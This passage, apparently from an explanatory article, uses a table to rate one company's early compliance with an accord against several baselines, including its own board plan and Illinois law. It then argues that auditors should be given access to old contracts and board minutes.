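| Did it comply? | Yes, 13 days early |
| Depth, if its practice at signing had continued | An audit that would not have happened |
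| Depth, against its own plan | About six months earlier |
| Depth, against the Illinois law alone | A year or more earlier |
| Is it adequate? | Unknown until the auditor's access and findings are public |

The board's plan is the best of these baselines because it is specific and the directors approved it before anyone had proposed the accord. It is also the one outsiders are least likely to see. If companies gave the new auditors access to old contracts and board minutes, the auditors could certify in their first reports what each company was doing, and planning to do, before it signed.
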